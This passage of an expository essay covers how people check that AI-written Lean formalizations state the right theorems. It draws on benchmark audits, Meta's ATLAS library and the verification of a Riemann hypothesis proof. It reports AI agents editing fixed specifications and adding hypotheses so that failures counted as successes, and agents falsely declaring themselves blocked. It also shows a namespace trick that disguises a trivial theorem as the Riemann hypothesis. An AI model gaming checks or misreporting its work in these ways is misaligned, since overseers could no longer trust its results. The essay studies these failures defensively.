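2. The system defined "congruent number" as `True`, which counts as a declaration. Porto strengthened the instructions against trivial definitions.
3. For the same paper, the system then defined the notion correctly but left out the theorem about it.
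4. A file had a placeholder, `sorry`, inside a definition that the theorem relied on.
5. A paper claimed that two conditions were equivalent, and the translation stated only that one implies the other. Its definitions were all correct.

The misplaced `sorry` is easier to miss than it sounds. Porto was testing statements only, so the system could write `sorry` in place of every proof. This code compiles, and Lean gives the same warning about both declarations:

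```
def Congruent (n : ℕ) : Prop := sorry

theorem five_congruent : Congruent 5 := sorry
```

The placeholder in the theorem stands for a proof that nobody has supplied yet, but the one in the definition leaves unstated what there is to prove.

Most of these criteria concern a file's form, such as whether it contains a theorem and where the placeholders are. The definition of a congruent number that allows only whole-number sides would have met all of them, because it is neither empty nor trivial and a complete theorem can follow it.

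Porto concludes that no automatic test can replace a human reader. The example is a translation of a theorem about percolation, a model of how connections spread through a random network. The translation defined an event as the set of all possible outcomes, which makes it certain to happen. Porto is right that no rule about the form of a file would catch this error. Lean could catch it if someone asked for a proof that the event sometimes fails to happen, which is how tests with true and false claims work. But a person still has to choose which claim to test, or check a model's choice.

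Porto also read the translations from a small study of ten papers. Five were withdrawn by their authors because the results were already known, and the other five were comparison papers from the same fields and years. Of the seven translations that compiled, the four from withdrawn papers were faithful and the three from comparison papers were not. In two of those three, the fault was in a definition.

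The difference between the groups probably means little, because Porto had picked the AI model for its performance on the same five withdrawn papers, and the comparison papers tended to have longer statements. The study shows that these faults occur in translations of real research papers, but not how often, since it covered seven translations and relied on a single reader who knew which group each came from.

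### Errors in benchmarks

The reference versions that researchers use to score AI systems also contain errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, a 2026 ICML paper, audits five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI provers. Automatic checkers scanned about ten thousand problems and produced 4,833 findings. The tools confirmed 398 of these, including false statements, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms.

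The paper names natural-number subtraction as one cause of these defects. Suppose a problem says that if a − b = 0, then a = b. If the Lean version uses natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so the statement is false, and Lean can confirm this counterexample. No prover can solve such a problem, so including it unfairly lowers provers' scores. A problem with contradictory hypotheses can unfairly raise scores, because a prover can solve it without doing the intended mathematics. When the researchers corrected defective problems, some of the reported scores rose and others fell.

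The other 4,435 findings are warnings, not confirmed errors. A warning about subtraction is harmless if the second number is never larger than the first. On the other hand, 398 is a minimum, because Lean can't certify that a true, non-trivial statement is the wrong one. We can't tell from either number how many of the ten thousand problems are unfaithful.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gets much closer to a real error rate for a smaller benchmark, CLEVER. Each of its 161 entries contains a short description of a programming task in ordinary language and a specification, a formal definition of a correct program. A person wrote the specification in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the human-written one. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification.

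Three AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempted the tasks. An agent that thought two specifications could not be proved equivalent had to argue either that one of them was wrong or that both were defensible readings of the description. Sosso and colleagues combined and inspected the reports from Claude's runs, and concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team then reviewed and accepted every finding.

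In 15 problems, the person who wrote the specification had used "and" where it should have said "if ... then". Suppose that a program is meant to pick out the even numbers in a list. The first line below is a reasonable part of its specification, and the second contains the error:

```
∀ x ∈ input, x % 2 = 0 → x ∈ output
∀ x ∈ input, x % 2 = 0 ∧ x ∈ output
```

The first line means that every even number in the input also appears in the output. The second also requires every number in the input to be even, so no program can satisfy it for a list containing 3. Mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean, such as this one, affected 48 of the 80 specifications. Most of the other mistakes came from misinterpreting the task description.

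This evidence is stronger than that from the other reviews because the audit covered every entry and the people with the most reason to defend the specifications agreed that they were wrong. However, they saw the arguments against each specification before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which had no part in compiling the list, together flagged 77 of the 81 faulty entries (the 80 specifications and one with a faulty supporting definition). An earlier method that tested the specifications on automatically generated inputs had flagged only 18 entries.

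The errors also distorted the benchmark's results. By CLEVER's standard, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 67 of the 161 entries. Accepting every defensible reading of the descriptions raises the figure to 159, although this higher count relies largely on the agent's own judgment.

### Comparing a definition and using it

CLEVER also provides a comparison between two ways of finding a faulty definition. When Claude only had to write a program and prove that it met the human-written specification, it reported a fault in 44 of the 81 faulty entries. In another 34, it proved a program correct against the faulty specification. Comparing the specification with an independently written one exposed most of the faults that Claude had missed while writing and proving programs.

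Faults that made a specification too loose were especially easy to miss. In an exploratory analysis, Claude produced a verified program for 13 of the 17 entries with this kind of fault, but for only 21 of the other 64. As in the formalization of Gallier's logic textbook, building on a definition was more likely to reveal that it was too strict than that it was too loose.

The comparison itself had a loophole. If P and Q are the two specifications, CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program f,

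(f satisfies P on every input) ↔ (f satisfies Q on every input).

If specifications P and Q each contain a requirement that is impossible to meet on some input, no program satisfies either, and the statement that they are equivalent is vacuously true. A specification for sorting a list and one for adding up its members would count as equivalent if each contained one such requirement. Claude proved two vacuous equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring P and Q to agree on each input separately, or asking for a program shown to satisfy each.

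For another 13 entries, the human-written specification was sound, but none of the AI-written ones matched it because they were based on a different reading of the description. These disagreements were mostly about which inputs a program should handle. For example, a description of a program that finds the largest number in a list may not mention empty lists. One author might exclude them and another might return 0, and both choices fit the description. A benchmark with a single reference has to reject one of the two, so its error count will include some translations that are based on a different but valid reading.

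### Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks

All these reviews covered collections small enough to read or simple enough to scan. In May 2026, researchers at Meta announced a much larger one in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Their system, AutoformBot, uses thousands of AI agents to translate textbooks into Lean. From 26 open-access textbooks, it produced ATLAS, a library of over 45,000 declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. 科研空间's reading notes on the paper give the reported success rate as 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71%.

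Lean users soon began examining the library and discussing it on Zulip, a chat platform where much of the community meets. Bastounis and colleagues quote three of them. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which, according to the paper, the system had formalized 56% of the target statements. He could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent, apparently the co-author of the study of Grothendieck's theorem, looked at a book on algebraic geometry with a claimed rate of about 60%. He reported that the system had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced something useful.

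McCarthy's objection is more serious for faithfulness. Meta's system checked its translations for faithfulness, but Bastounis and colleagues say that other AI models did most of the checking. If McCarthy is right, those models let through every bad translation that the paper counted in that book. This is believable, since judge models often miss the same errors. Still, the quoted comment is one reader's summary and doesn't list the errors.

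Nugent objects instead that in this book the system contributed nothing that Lean users didn't already have. A result that repeats Mathlib is probably faithful, because people have already reviewed the definitions it uses. But the repetition suggests that the system could not write the missing definitions the rest of the book depended on, or could not prove anything with them.

Bastounis and colleagues write that the community "swiftly refuted" Meta's claims. The headline percentages look badly misleading for the two books the readers describe. But these readers chose which books to open, perhaps because they knew the subject or because something already looked wrong, so their findings may not hold for the other 24. Experts could settle the matter by reading a random sample of the 2,855 statements. Even 100 would give a fairly good estimate of how many are faithful.

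Bastounis and colleagues don't quote any reply from Meta. In slides from June, Meta (2026) repeated the totals for the library and listed work with Lean experts on faithfulness checking, "anti-cheating" and quality control among the next steps. Meta seems to concede that more checking is necessary, although it doesn't present this work as an answer to critics. It also describes a failure it calls "infrastructure panic", in which agents give up once they find that something they need is missing. That would explain what Nugent saw in the algebraic geometry book.

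### Approving the statement first

People can avoid some of these problems by approving a statement before an AI agent starts on the proof and then preventing the agent from changing it. Ilin and Nugent did the first part when they wrote Grothendieck's theorem in Lean themselves. The experiments on CLEVER show why the second part is necessary. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file that were off limits. For instance, it added a hypothesis to a theorem it was supposed to prove or rewrote a fixed specification, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues responded with software that compared each file with the original, restored any fixed text and had the agent continue.

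Freezing a statement prevents the agent from changing it but doesn't correct errors already in it. People wrote the specifications in CLEVER, and freezing them would have preserved 80 errors. The method also works best when a library already defines every term in the statement, as Mathlib did for Grothendieck's theorem. If a project needs many new definitions, people also have to approve the ones its main theorem depends on.

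An agent that has to work from a fixed text therefore needs a way to report errors in it. In the CLEVER audit, agents could declare a task impossible if they gave an argument. A further analysis with Claude then traced each fault to the human-written specification, the agent's own specification or the program.

Ilin and Nugent gave their agents the opposite instruction. The agents tended to declare themselves blocked, or blame a gap in Mathlib, when a proof was merely difficult, so the prompts forbade such claims. That was reasonable because mathematicians had proved the theorem long ago and experts had written the statement. If a definition were faulty, the same instruction would push an agent towards the kind of workaround that spread errors through the formalization of Gallier's textbook. Requiring a counterexample or a detailed argument for each complaint, as in the CLEVER audit, discourages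 excuses while still allowing agents to report real faults.

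## Checking the statement of a proof too long to read

The kernel checks the steps of a proof, so reviewers can find out what it proves by reading only the statement and the definitions it uses. This matters most when an AI system has produced millions of lines of proof, but Lean users had already worked out how to review proofs this way on a smaller project that people wrote by hand.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

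In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about liquid vector spaces. Slides by Lean (2026) quote Scholze, a Fields medallist, as having "some small lingering doubts" about the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin finished formalizing it in July 2022, after making only minor corrections. According to the slides, the team checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

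The final theorem is short. This is roughly how it looked in the version of Lean they used:

```
theorem liquid_tensor_experiment (S : Profinite) (V : pBanach p) :
  ∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0
```

`S` and `V` are two kinds of space, `ℳ_{p'} S` is a space of measures on `S`, and `p'` and `p` are numbers with 0 < p' < p ≤ 1. The theorem is that the groups written `Ext` are all zero from index 1 on. An expert can compare this line with Scholze's wording in a minute or two.

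Each symbol in the theorem's statement stands for a definition, and many of those definitions were not in Mathlib. `Ext` is the obvious worry, because the theorem would have been trivial if the team had accidentally defined every `Ext` group to be zero. One way to rule this out is to compute an `Ext` group that should not be zero. For ordinary commutative groups, `Ext 1 A B` records the ways of building a larger group that contains B and leaves A when B is factored out. If B is the integers and A is the group with two elements, there are two ways, so the `Ext` group has two elements and is not zero.

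Commelin's team kept the main statement in a short file, separate from the proof, and supplied examples like this for the definitions behind it. They also proved characterization theorems, which show that a defined object is the only one, up to renaming, with a stated list of properties. For example, Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of rational numbers. The real numbers form an ordered field (they have the usual arithmetic and ordering) in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and any two such fields are the same up to renaming. If Lean proves this of Mathlib's `ℝ`, a reader doesn't have to follow the construction to trust the definition.

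Unlike a list of examples, a characterization theorem covers every case. The reader still has to understand the Lean versions of "ordered field" and "least upper bound", but these are much more familiar than the construction. The main limitation is that the theorem requires a suitable list of properties, which mathematicians usually haven't found yet for a new notion.

### Running the tests on congruent numbers

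The four candidate definitions of a congruent number are good examples to try these tests on. D1 is the correct definition, D2 is `True`, D3 allows only whole-number sides, and D4 mistakenly admits 0.

The easiest test is a positive case, a number known to be congruent. To prove that 5 is congruent, one gives Lean the sides of a triangle and lets it do the arithmetic:

```
example : D1 5 :=
  ⟨by norm_num, 3/2, 20/3, 41/6, by norm_num, by norm_num,
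    by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩

example : D2 5 := trivial
```

D1, D2 and D4 all pass for both 5 and 6. D3 passes for 6 but fails for 5. D2 passes every positive case.

A negative case immediately shows that D2 is wrong. Pierre de Fermat proved in the 17th century that 1 is not a congruent number. If it were, there would be a right triangle with rational sides and area 1. Multiplying its sides by a common denominator would give a right triangle with whole-number sides whose area is a square, so it is enough to show that no such triangle exists.

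Suppose there is a right triangle with whole-number sides whose area is a square, and take the one with the smallest area. Its sides have no common factor, because dividing by that factor would give a smaller example. By an ancient formula, the sides are then p² − q², 2pq and p² + q², where p and q have no common factor and exactly one of them is even. The area is pq(p + q)(p − q). No two of these four factors have a common factor, and their product is a square, so each of them is a square. Write p + q = u² and p − q = v². Both u and v are odd, so (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2 are whole numbers. Their squares add up to (u² + v²)/2 = p, which is a square, so they are the short sides of another whole-number right triangle. Its area is (u² − v²)/8 = q/4, which is a square smaller than the original area, contradicting our choice of triangle.

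People writing tests tend to neglect negative cases, perhaps because a negative case needs an argument about all triangles, while a positive case needs only one triangle. D1, D3 and D4 pass this negative case. D2 fails because Lean accepts a one-word proof of `D2 1`.

The last test compares the definition with a different description of the same numbers. A positive integer n is congruent exactly when there are three rational squares spaced n apart. For 5, the squares of 31/12, 41/12 and 49/12 are 961/144, 1681/144 and 2401/144, and each gap is 720/144, which is 5. To get the squares from a triangle with sides a, b and c, take (a − b)/2, c/2 and (a + b)/2. To get back from squares of r, s and t, take the sides t − r, t + r and 2s. Here is the comparison for D4:

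```
def Spaced (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ r s t : ℚ, s^2 - r^2 = n ∧ t^2 - s^2 = n

theorem D4_iff_spaced (n : ℕ) : D4 n ↔ Spaced n :=
  ⟨fun ⟨a, b, c, h1, h2⟩ => ⟨(a - b) / 2, c / 2, (a + b) / 2,
      by linear_combination h2 / 2 - h1 / 4,
      by linear_combination h2 / 2 + h1 / 4⟩,
   fun ⟨r, s, t, h1, h2⟩ => ⟨t - r, t + r, 2 * s,
      by linear_combination 2 * h2 - 2 * h1,
      by linear_combination h1 + h2⟩⟩
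```

`Spaced` wrongly accepts 0, because three equal squares are spaced 0 apart, and D4 has the same error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that D4 is correct, even though it covers every natural number and `Spaced` doesn't mention triangles. The correct definition, D1, rejects 0 and so fails the test. Adding `0 < n` to `Spaced` makes D1 pass and D4 fail.

| Definition | 5 and 6 are congruent | 1 is not | Equivalent to `Spaced` | Equivalent to `Spaced` with 0 < n |
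|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 (correct) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| D2 (`True`) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D3 (whole-number sides) | Fail for 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| D4 (admits 0) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Someone who ran only the first three tests would choose D4 over the correct definition. An equivalence is strong evidence when the two descriptions are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but here both came from the same informal habit of writing "n" and assuming it is positive. Testing 0 directly would have caught the error, and trying the smallest value a type allows takes almost no effort.

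### What Mathlib means by the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Alpöge did not publish a human-readable version and acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. On the day of the release, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that the review would probably take weeks.

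The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be.

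Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) is 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The difficult part is `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of this function to Mathlib, along with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

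The sum cannot serve as the definition, because it does not converge at any of the zeros. Mathlib instead begins with an integral that gives a well-behaved function Λ₀(s) for every s. It then uses two formulas:

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

ζ(s) = Λ(s) / (π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2))

The gamma function, Γ, extends the factorial to complex numbers. Both formulas break down at certain points, and Lean fills in default values there, so a careful reader has to check each of those points:

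- At −2, −4, −6 and so on, Γ(s/2) is infinite on paper. Mathlib gives it the default value 0, and dividing by 0 gives 0. This happens to be the right value of ζ.
- At 0, the same defaults would again give ζ(0) = 0, but the right value is −1/2. Mathlib therefore sets the value at 0 separately.
- At 1, ζ has no value on paper because it grows without limit. In Lean, 1/(1 − 1) is 0, and what remains is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. So Lean's ζ(1) is about −0.98.

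If Lean's definition of the zeta function did not treat 0 separately, the function would have a zero with real part 0 that the statement does not exclude. That single value would make the Riemann hypothesis false in Lean, and a proof of a few lines would refute it. The value at 1 is mathematically meaningless but harmless. It isn't 0, and the statement would exclude s = 1 even if it were.

A reader who would rather not check the construction can use two theorems from Mathlib:

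```
example (s : ℂ) (hs : 1 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s :=
  zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_cpow hs

example (s : ℂ) (hs : s ≠ 1) : DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s :=
  differentiableAt_riemannZeta hs
```

Two theorems characterize `riemannZeta`, apart from its value at 1. The first is that it equals the familiar sum when the real part of s is greater than 1. (The Lean sum starts at n = 0, but that term is 1/0, which adds nothing.) The second is that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Complex differentiability is such a strong condition that, by a standard result, only one function can meet both requirements away from 1. The second theorem would also have exposed a wrong value at 0, because the function would have jumped there and so wouldn't have been differentiable.

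This is much better evidence than anyone has for most AI-written definitions. It depends on more than a century of complex analysis, from which the authors knew what to prove about their function. The definition also predates the proof, so Claude could not have adjusted it to make the hypothesis easier.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to interpret claims that a proof is "checked in Lean". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of his formalization project, advises readers to run some tests first if an AI system wrote the code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarizes his four questions: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

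On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in Alpöge's favour in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full. They declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the proof and the statement it proves. They could do so quickly because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. The proof's 17 million lines do not affect the meaning of `RiemannHypothesis`, which depends only on definitions in Mathlib.

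Someone did have to confirm that Alpöge's library proves Mathlib's statement rather than another with the same name. The danger is easy to illustrate:

```
import Mathlib

namespace Zeta

def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True

theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := trivial

end Zeta
```

The last theorem proves only `True`, although it appears to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean uses the local definition instead of Mathlib's inside the section called `Zeta`. The theorem uses no axioms, so checking its list of axioms would not reveal the problem. The trick is obvious in a file this short, but a reader could easily miss it among 175,187 files.

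To exclude this, the communities wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. The comparator tool and a similar function in a newer proof checker, con-leche, confirmed that the library's theorem matches that file. The American Institute of Mathematics uses the same approach in a list of open problems written in Lean. Its entry for the hypothesis is a theorem whose statement is `RiemannHypothesis`. The comment on that entry mentions only zeros with real part between 0 and 1, while Mathlib's version covers every zero except the negative even integers. The two are equivalent because mathematicians proved long ago that all zeros other than the negative even integers lie in that strip.

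A Lean community (2025) discussion shows what can happen without a trusted target. Jonathan Washburn shared a Lean project with a theorem called `RH`. Another user found the theorem mathematically trivial and pointed out that it could not be applied to the zeta function. The theorem relied on a symmetry between s and 1 − s that zeta lacks, since ζ(−2) is 0 but ζ(3) is about 1.202. The project also contained a definition, described as a placeholder, that consisted only of `True`.

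Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the other checks on Alpöge's proof and published a record of them. Each check covers a different way in which the result could have been misleading:

| Check | Result | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the library | Dozens of people obtained the same exported proof | Missing or broken files |
| Listing the axioms | The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms | Extra assumptions or unfinished steps |
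| Comparing statements | Two tools found an exact match with Mathlib's hypothesis | A different claim under the same name |
| Running independent checkers | nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche accepted the proof | A flaw in one version of the kernel |

The independent checkers were fast. In Sutherland's record, as HeadTopics describes it, nanoda took less than 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three. Five files reached lean4lean's limit on the number of steps but passed once he raised it. According to the joint statement, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if the usual axioms of set theory are sound. These proofs are more reassuring than another independently written kernel would be, especially after the flaw in July that let a false proof past two checkers.

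The reports differ slightly on which checks had finished. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run of that check was still unfinished on 22 November. Someone else may have completed it first. The difference matters little to the result because many other checkers had accepted the whole proof.

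Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero". That estimate seems justified for the proof, but confidence in the statement comes from Mathlib's reviewers and from theorems such as the two above.

### Proving an equivalent statement

Sutherland also tested the meaning of the hypothesis by using Alpöge's proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to it. HeadTopics does not name them, but a result that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002 shows why such a test is useful. He proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every positive integer n satisfies

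σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × log H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3.

The inequality does not mention complex numbers or the zeta function. Even if Mathlib's definition of zeta contained an unnoticed mistake, a Lean proof of the inequality would still establish the actual Riemann hypothesis, because Lagarias's published theorem proves that the two are equivalent. Readers would need to trust only the much simpler definitions of divisors, sums, exponentials and logarithms.

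This evidence comes from the proof of the inequality itself, not from a Lean proof that the inequality and `RiemannHypothesis` are equivalent. Once Lean has proved both, their equivalence is trivial, as it is for any two theorems. As with the three spaced squares, the second description helps only if it avoids a mistake the first might contain. An inequality about divisors has so little in common with a definition by complex integrals that a shared mistake is hard to imagine.

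Alpöge's library also covers a generalized hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which extend the zeta function and help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the result applies to every such function but not to the much broader families of L-functions that some versions of the conjecture include. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, but Sutherland's comparison covered all five main theorems and showed that the library proves them as written. A number theorist who wants to use the generalized theorem should still read its statement, because "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" means different things to different people.

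### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well suited to this kind of review, because mathematicians agreed on what it meant and Mathlib already had the definitions. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, raises more questions about the statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth solutions to these equations always exist in three dimensions. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), written the day after OpenAI announced a solution in September, notes that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean.

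OpenAI's AI agents found a case in which the flow breaks down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question. The institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman, allows an outside force in a counterexample, although a proof that solutions always exist may assume there is none. A forced breakdown can therefore count as an answer under the official wording, but someone who cares about fluids with no outside force may reasonably feel that the interesting question is still open, and Lean cannot settle this disagreement.

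A theorem that no smooth solution exists becomes easier to prove if the definition of "solution" is too strict. If the definition required the fluid's speed never to exceed 1, for example, any faster flow would count as a breakdown. A theorem that solutions do exist becomes easier to prove if the definition is too loose. There is no report of such an error in OpenAI's theorem. Readers of Computational Complexity discussed the possibility, and one who had asked better-informed people thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean.

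OpenAI also published a paper that explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language, so a second question of faithfulness is whether the paper matches the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found lemmas in the paper that the code does not prove as written. For example, a condition involves four derivatives in one version and five in the other.

This complaint matters because having four derivatives does not guarantee a fifth. Differentiating x⁴|x| four times gives 120|x|, which has a corner at 0 and so no derivative there. An argument that needs only four derivatives may work for this function even though one that needs five fails. In a proof about whether a flow stays smooth, an author often has to keep track of the exact number of derivatives.

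The main theorem in Lean still stands despite the mismatch, because its proof uses the lemmas in the code. But the mismatch weakens the claim that Lean has checked the paper. A mathematician who uses one of the paper's lemmas in other work has no formal guarantee that it is true, even though the main theorem has passed every check. The paper's version may be correct or easy to repair, but someone still has to check it by hand.

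Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a paper, but it will come up as people write explanations of his proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk. A mistake in an explanation would not affect the certificate for the Lean theorem.

### Confidence in the theorem and acceptance of the proof

The Lean community's confidence in the Riemann proof doesn't extend to everything an AI system writes in Lean. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. The Xena post warns that in many of these cases nobody has yet systematically run the tests it recommends. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, which is an argument for formalizing more of them. But the code in the roughly 325 papers that have some could be anything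 from a full proof of the main theorem to a formal version of one minor lemma.

These papers will not get as much attention as the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people volunteered their time and computers for Alpöge's proof, and the statement was already available. A new theorem about an obscure object may need its own definitions, and perhaps five people would know whether those definitions are right. A Computational Complexity commenter warned that "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized".

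Besides a correct theorem, the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has since moved the Riemann hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of active ones, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*.

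On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the announcement of a formally verified proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) nevertheless says that mathematicians have yet to achieve "rigorous human understanding" and predicts that getting there will be arduous. The institute had been more cautious about Navier–Stokes, which its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called "apparently" settled in September. In November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians considered the proof probably correct but not fully vetted.

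The institute and the Lean community do not contradict each other. The community certified that a particular statement is a theorem and that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The institute is asking whether anyone can explain why it is true. People checked the meaning of the statement in a day because mathematicians had understood the zeta function for well over a century. They have not had that long to understand the ideas in the proof.

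## Proof assistants applied to philosophical concepts

The people who defined the zeta function in Mathlib knew beforehand which theorems a correct definition had to satisfy. Philosophers seldom have that advantage, because they disagree about what a concept such as essence or obligation implies. A proof assistant can still work out the consequences of a proposed definition. The most thoroughly studied example is the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

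### Gödel's definitions

In spring 1970, Gödel asked Dana Scott to preserve some of his papers, one of which sketched his ontological argument. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recall that Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, without permission, and that word spread quickly. Gödel's manuscript became known later.

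The argument concerns possibility and necessity, which logicians analyse with possible worlds. A proposition is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from that world, and possible if it is true at at least one of them. Isabelle has no built-in notion of necessity, so Benzmüller and Scott represent a proposition as a function from worlds to truth values and use this representation to define "necessarily".

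Gödel left one notion undefined, that of a positive property, which he described as positive in a "moral aesthetic sense". He then defined three others:

- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- A property is an essence of x if it necessarily implies every property that x has.
- x has necessary existence if, for each essence of x, there is necessarily something with that essence.

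His axioms are about positive properties:

- The conjunction of positive properties is positive.
- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- A positive property is necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.

### A contradiction in the manuscript

In 2013, the automatic theorem prover Leo-II derived a contradiction from the axioms in Gödel's manuscript on the ontological argument. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed the contradiction since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. Leo-II's output was hard to follow, and they spent a long time understanding it and reconstructing the proof in Isabelle.

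The trouble begins with a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. It implies every other property vacuously, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. Here is that step in Lean, simplified by ignoring the difference between existing and merely possible individuals:

```
variable {World Entity : Type} (R : World → World → Prop)

def NecImplies (p q : Entity → World → Prop) (w : World) : Prop :=
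  ∀ v, R w v → ∀ y, p y v → q y v

def Essence (p : Entity → World → Prop) (x : Entity) (w : World) : Prop :=
  ∀ q : Entity → World → Prop, q x w → NecImplies R p q w

theorem empty_essence (x : Entity) (w : World) :
    Essence R (fun _ _ => False) x w :=
  fun _ _ _ _ _ h => h.elim
```

`R w v` means that world `v` is accessible from world `w`, and `fun _ _ => False` is the property that nothing has at any world.

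An individual with necessary existence would need all its essences to have instances, including the impossible property of being different from oneself. So nothing can have necessary existence, and necessary existence therefore vacuously implies every property, including being identical to oneself and being different from oneself. Since Gödel's axioms make necessary existence positive, they make both of these properties positive, although they also state that only one of a property and its negation can be positive.

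The definition of essence is odd, but like any ordinary definition, it can't introduce a contradiction by itself. The contradiction comes from an axiom about necessary existence, whose meaning depends on that definition.

Scott's version avoids the problem by requiring x to have the property that is its essence. In the Lean code, adding `p x w ∧` at the start of the body of `Essence` makes `empty_essence` unprovable. Scott made the change because it seemed natural, without knowing about the contradiction. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, confirmed that the resulting axioms are consistent by finding a model with one world and one individual.

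The philosopher Robert Adams had come close to discovering the axioms' inconsistency by hand. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, quote his remark that a property necessarily false of everything would have to be an essence of x. Adams saw that this had undesirable consequences but did not call the axioms inconsistent.

### Two repairs and a footnote

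Benzmüller and Scott found a second way to remove the contradiction. It changes the meaning of "necessarily implies" so that the impossible property no longer implies anything, and it keeps the definition of essence as it was. Nitpick found models for this version too, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either repair. Historical evidence favours Scott's, because the missing condition appears in Gödel's earlier notes, but Benzmüller and Scott still consider it an open question whether Gödel left it out on purpose.

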